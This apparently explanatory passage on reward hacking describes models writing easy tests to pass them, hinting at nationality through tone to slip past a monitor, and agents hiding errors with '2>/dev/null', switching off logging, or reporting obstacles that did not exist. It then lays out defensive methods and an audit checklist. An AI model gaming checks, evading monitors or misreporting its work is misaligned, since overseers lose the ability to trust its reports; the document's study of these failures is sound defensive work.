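In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivially easy tests, and its programs passed them but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with Farquhar and colleagues' method earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

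In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch this. With the new method, the decisions did not depend on nationality.

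The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one variant, a frozen copy of the model completed the task and the result determined the approval score. The model again learned to hint at nationality, because the frozen copy responded to the hints. Farquhar and colleagues cite this result as an argument against hindsight feedback.

The two approaches suit different problems. A customer who buys the wrong television can see the harm in the result, so hindsight helps. In the loan task, using nationality improves the measured result but is objectionable as a method, so feedback on results rewards it. The CUDA task combines a bad result, the broken installation, with a bad method, concealing it.

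Farquhar and colleagues' method doesn't help against manipulation within a single step, such as adding `2>/dev/null` to a command to hide its errors. If the overseer approves each command before seeing its output, the agent gains nothing from a cleaner log, but it could still gain from a command that merely looks sensible. If approval depends on the log, the agent again has an incentive to hide errors. The method would help more against an agent that switches off logging early in a run so that it can fail unnoticed later.

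With this method, the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can foresee, and misses good plans that would surprise people. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to try better monitoring first. The method also doesn't provide any of the numbers needed for a divergence bound. It removes one reason for hiding to become more common during training, but training could still have that effect by accident.

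### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

The correlation bound of Laidlaw and colleagues penalizes divergence according to how well the proxy tracks the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation r, measured over the reference policy's behaviour. They consider every true reward that has this correlation with the proxy, and choose the policy that does best under the worst of them. Write z for the proxy gain divided by σ_proxy. Then

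true gain / σ_true ≥ r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²)

as long as the trained policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does. Elsewhere the correlation says nothing, so the worst-case reward could be arbitrarily low.

This floor is much higher than the earlier one when the correlation is weak. With r = 0.4, χ² = 1 and no proxy gain, it allows a loss of 0.92 standard deviations, while the earlier floor allows 2.29. In the test case, where r is 0.992, the two floors are almost identical, with the new one allowing a loss of 0.0503 and the earlier one 0.0504.

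Liu and colleagues say a developer cannot check r without outcome data. They propose estimating r from a sample with known true rewards and using the lower end of a confidence interval, and they acknowledge that there is otherwise no principled way to choose r. Even such a sample can mislead when hidden failures are rare. In the test case, 50 reference runs will more likely than not contain no hidden failures. The proxy then matches the true return in every run, so the estimate of r is exactly 1 and the usual confidence interval has zero width.

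A developer could assume a low value of r, but guessing is risky. In the test case, any r below 0.996 would make the worst-case objective prefer the reference policy to the trained one. Liu and colleagues' results for the tomato-watering robot show the risk. The reference policy's true return there was 5.96.

| Assumed r | True return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1.34 |
| 0.2 | 7.79 | −0.72 |
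| 0.4 | 8.24 | −1.37 |
| 0.6 | 6.65 | −1.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | −1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −5.49 |

The true return collapsed when r was either too low or too high. The worst-case return can be calculated without outcome data, though it is on a different scale. Choosing the r with the highest worst-case return would have led to r = 0.2 and a good policy. However, the worst-case return was slightly higher at r = 0.7, which gave a very bad policy, than at r = 0.4, which gave the best one. It also leaves out any behaviour that never appeared in the reference policy's runs.

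Pessimism can reduce quality even when the proxy is fairly good. When Wang and colleagues maximized the worst-case reward among all rewards within a fixed distance of the learned one, quality peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO. Minimizing the worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the same reward, gave 1.43. Using regret avoids penalizing a policy for a reward under which every policy would do badly. But the experiment measured quality with a second reward model, so the gain concerns reward-model error. We can't tell from the labels how large a distance would cover observation error as well.

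### Asking the model

The agent may have information showing that the installation failed. If it reliably reported the failure, the evaluator would learn of it without an audit. Getting a model to reveal such information is the problem researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge."

Asking the policy what it did does not by itself solve the problem, because the policy also controls its answer. If evaluators judge the answer by the log, "I stopped after the drivers" will earn as much approval after a hidden failure as after a real early stop. Current models can give false accounts of their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, reported obstacles that did not exist.

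In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved. They point out that a developer who asks the model no longer needs to know what the evaluator believes, but faces the new difficulty of finding out what the model believes and translating it into human concepts.

Some evidence suggests that a few correct labels can bring out knowledge a model already has. Mallen and Belrose needed only ten to get GPT-4o-mini to judge answers on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, with 92% accuracy. But people already know the answers to that test. For hidden failures, the correct labels have to come from audits, and the model's answers on unaudited runs can be trusted only if it is as honest on those runs as on audited ones.

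### A checklist for the CUDA agent

1. Write an outcome check that runs after the agent has lost access to the machine. It should test whether CUDA works and look for failed attempts in the command record. Try it on 60 runs with deliberately hidden failures. If it finds all of them, it misses fewer than about 5% of failures of that kind.
2. Record commands and exit statuses where the agent can't change them, and show both to the evaluators and the reward model.
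3. If most labels still have to come from the log alone, train on those first and on the well-informed ones afterwards. Choose the runs for the costly labels at random, with extra silent logs.
4. Audit 300 runs of the reference policy on the tasks planned for training. If it hides failures in 1% of runs, about three will turn up. Three in 300 shows only that the base rate is below about 2.6%, so always hiding would need at least 3.7 nats and not 4.6. Use the same runs to estimate how much the evaluator underestimates the reference policy.
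5. Set a divergence limit over everything the agent writes in a complete run. At a base rate of 2.6%, a chi-squared limit of 0.1 keeps hiding below 8% of runs.
6. Freeze the trained policy and audit 300 new runs. If none contains a hidden failure or any other overestimated outcome, such runs make up less than about 1% of the total. Suppose the ratings still come from the log, and the reference policy stops early in 20% of runs, each of which the evaluator underestimates by 1.5. An apparent gain above 0.135 + 0.3 = 0.435 then means that the true return has risen.
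7. If the audit does find hidden failures, change what the evaluators and the reward model can see, retrain, and audit fresh runs. Penalizing only the failures that the audit found would favour the ones it misses.
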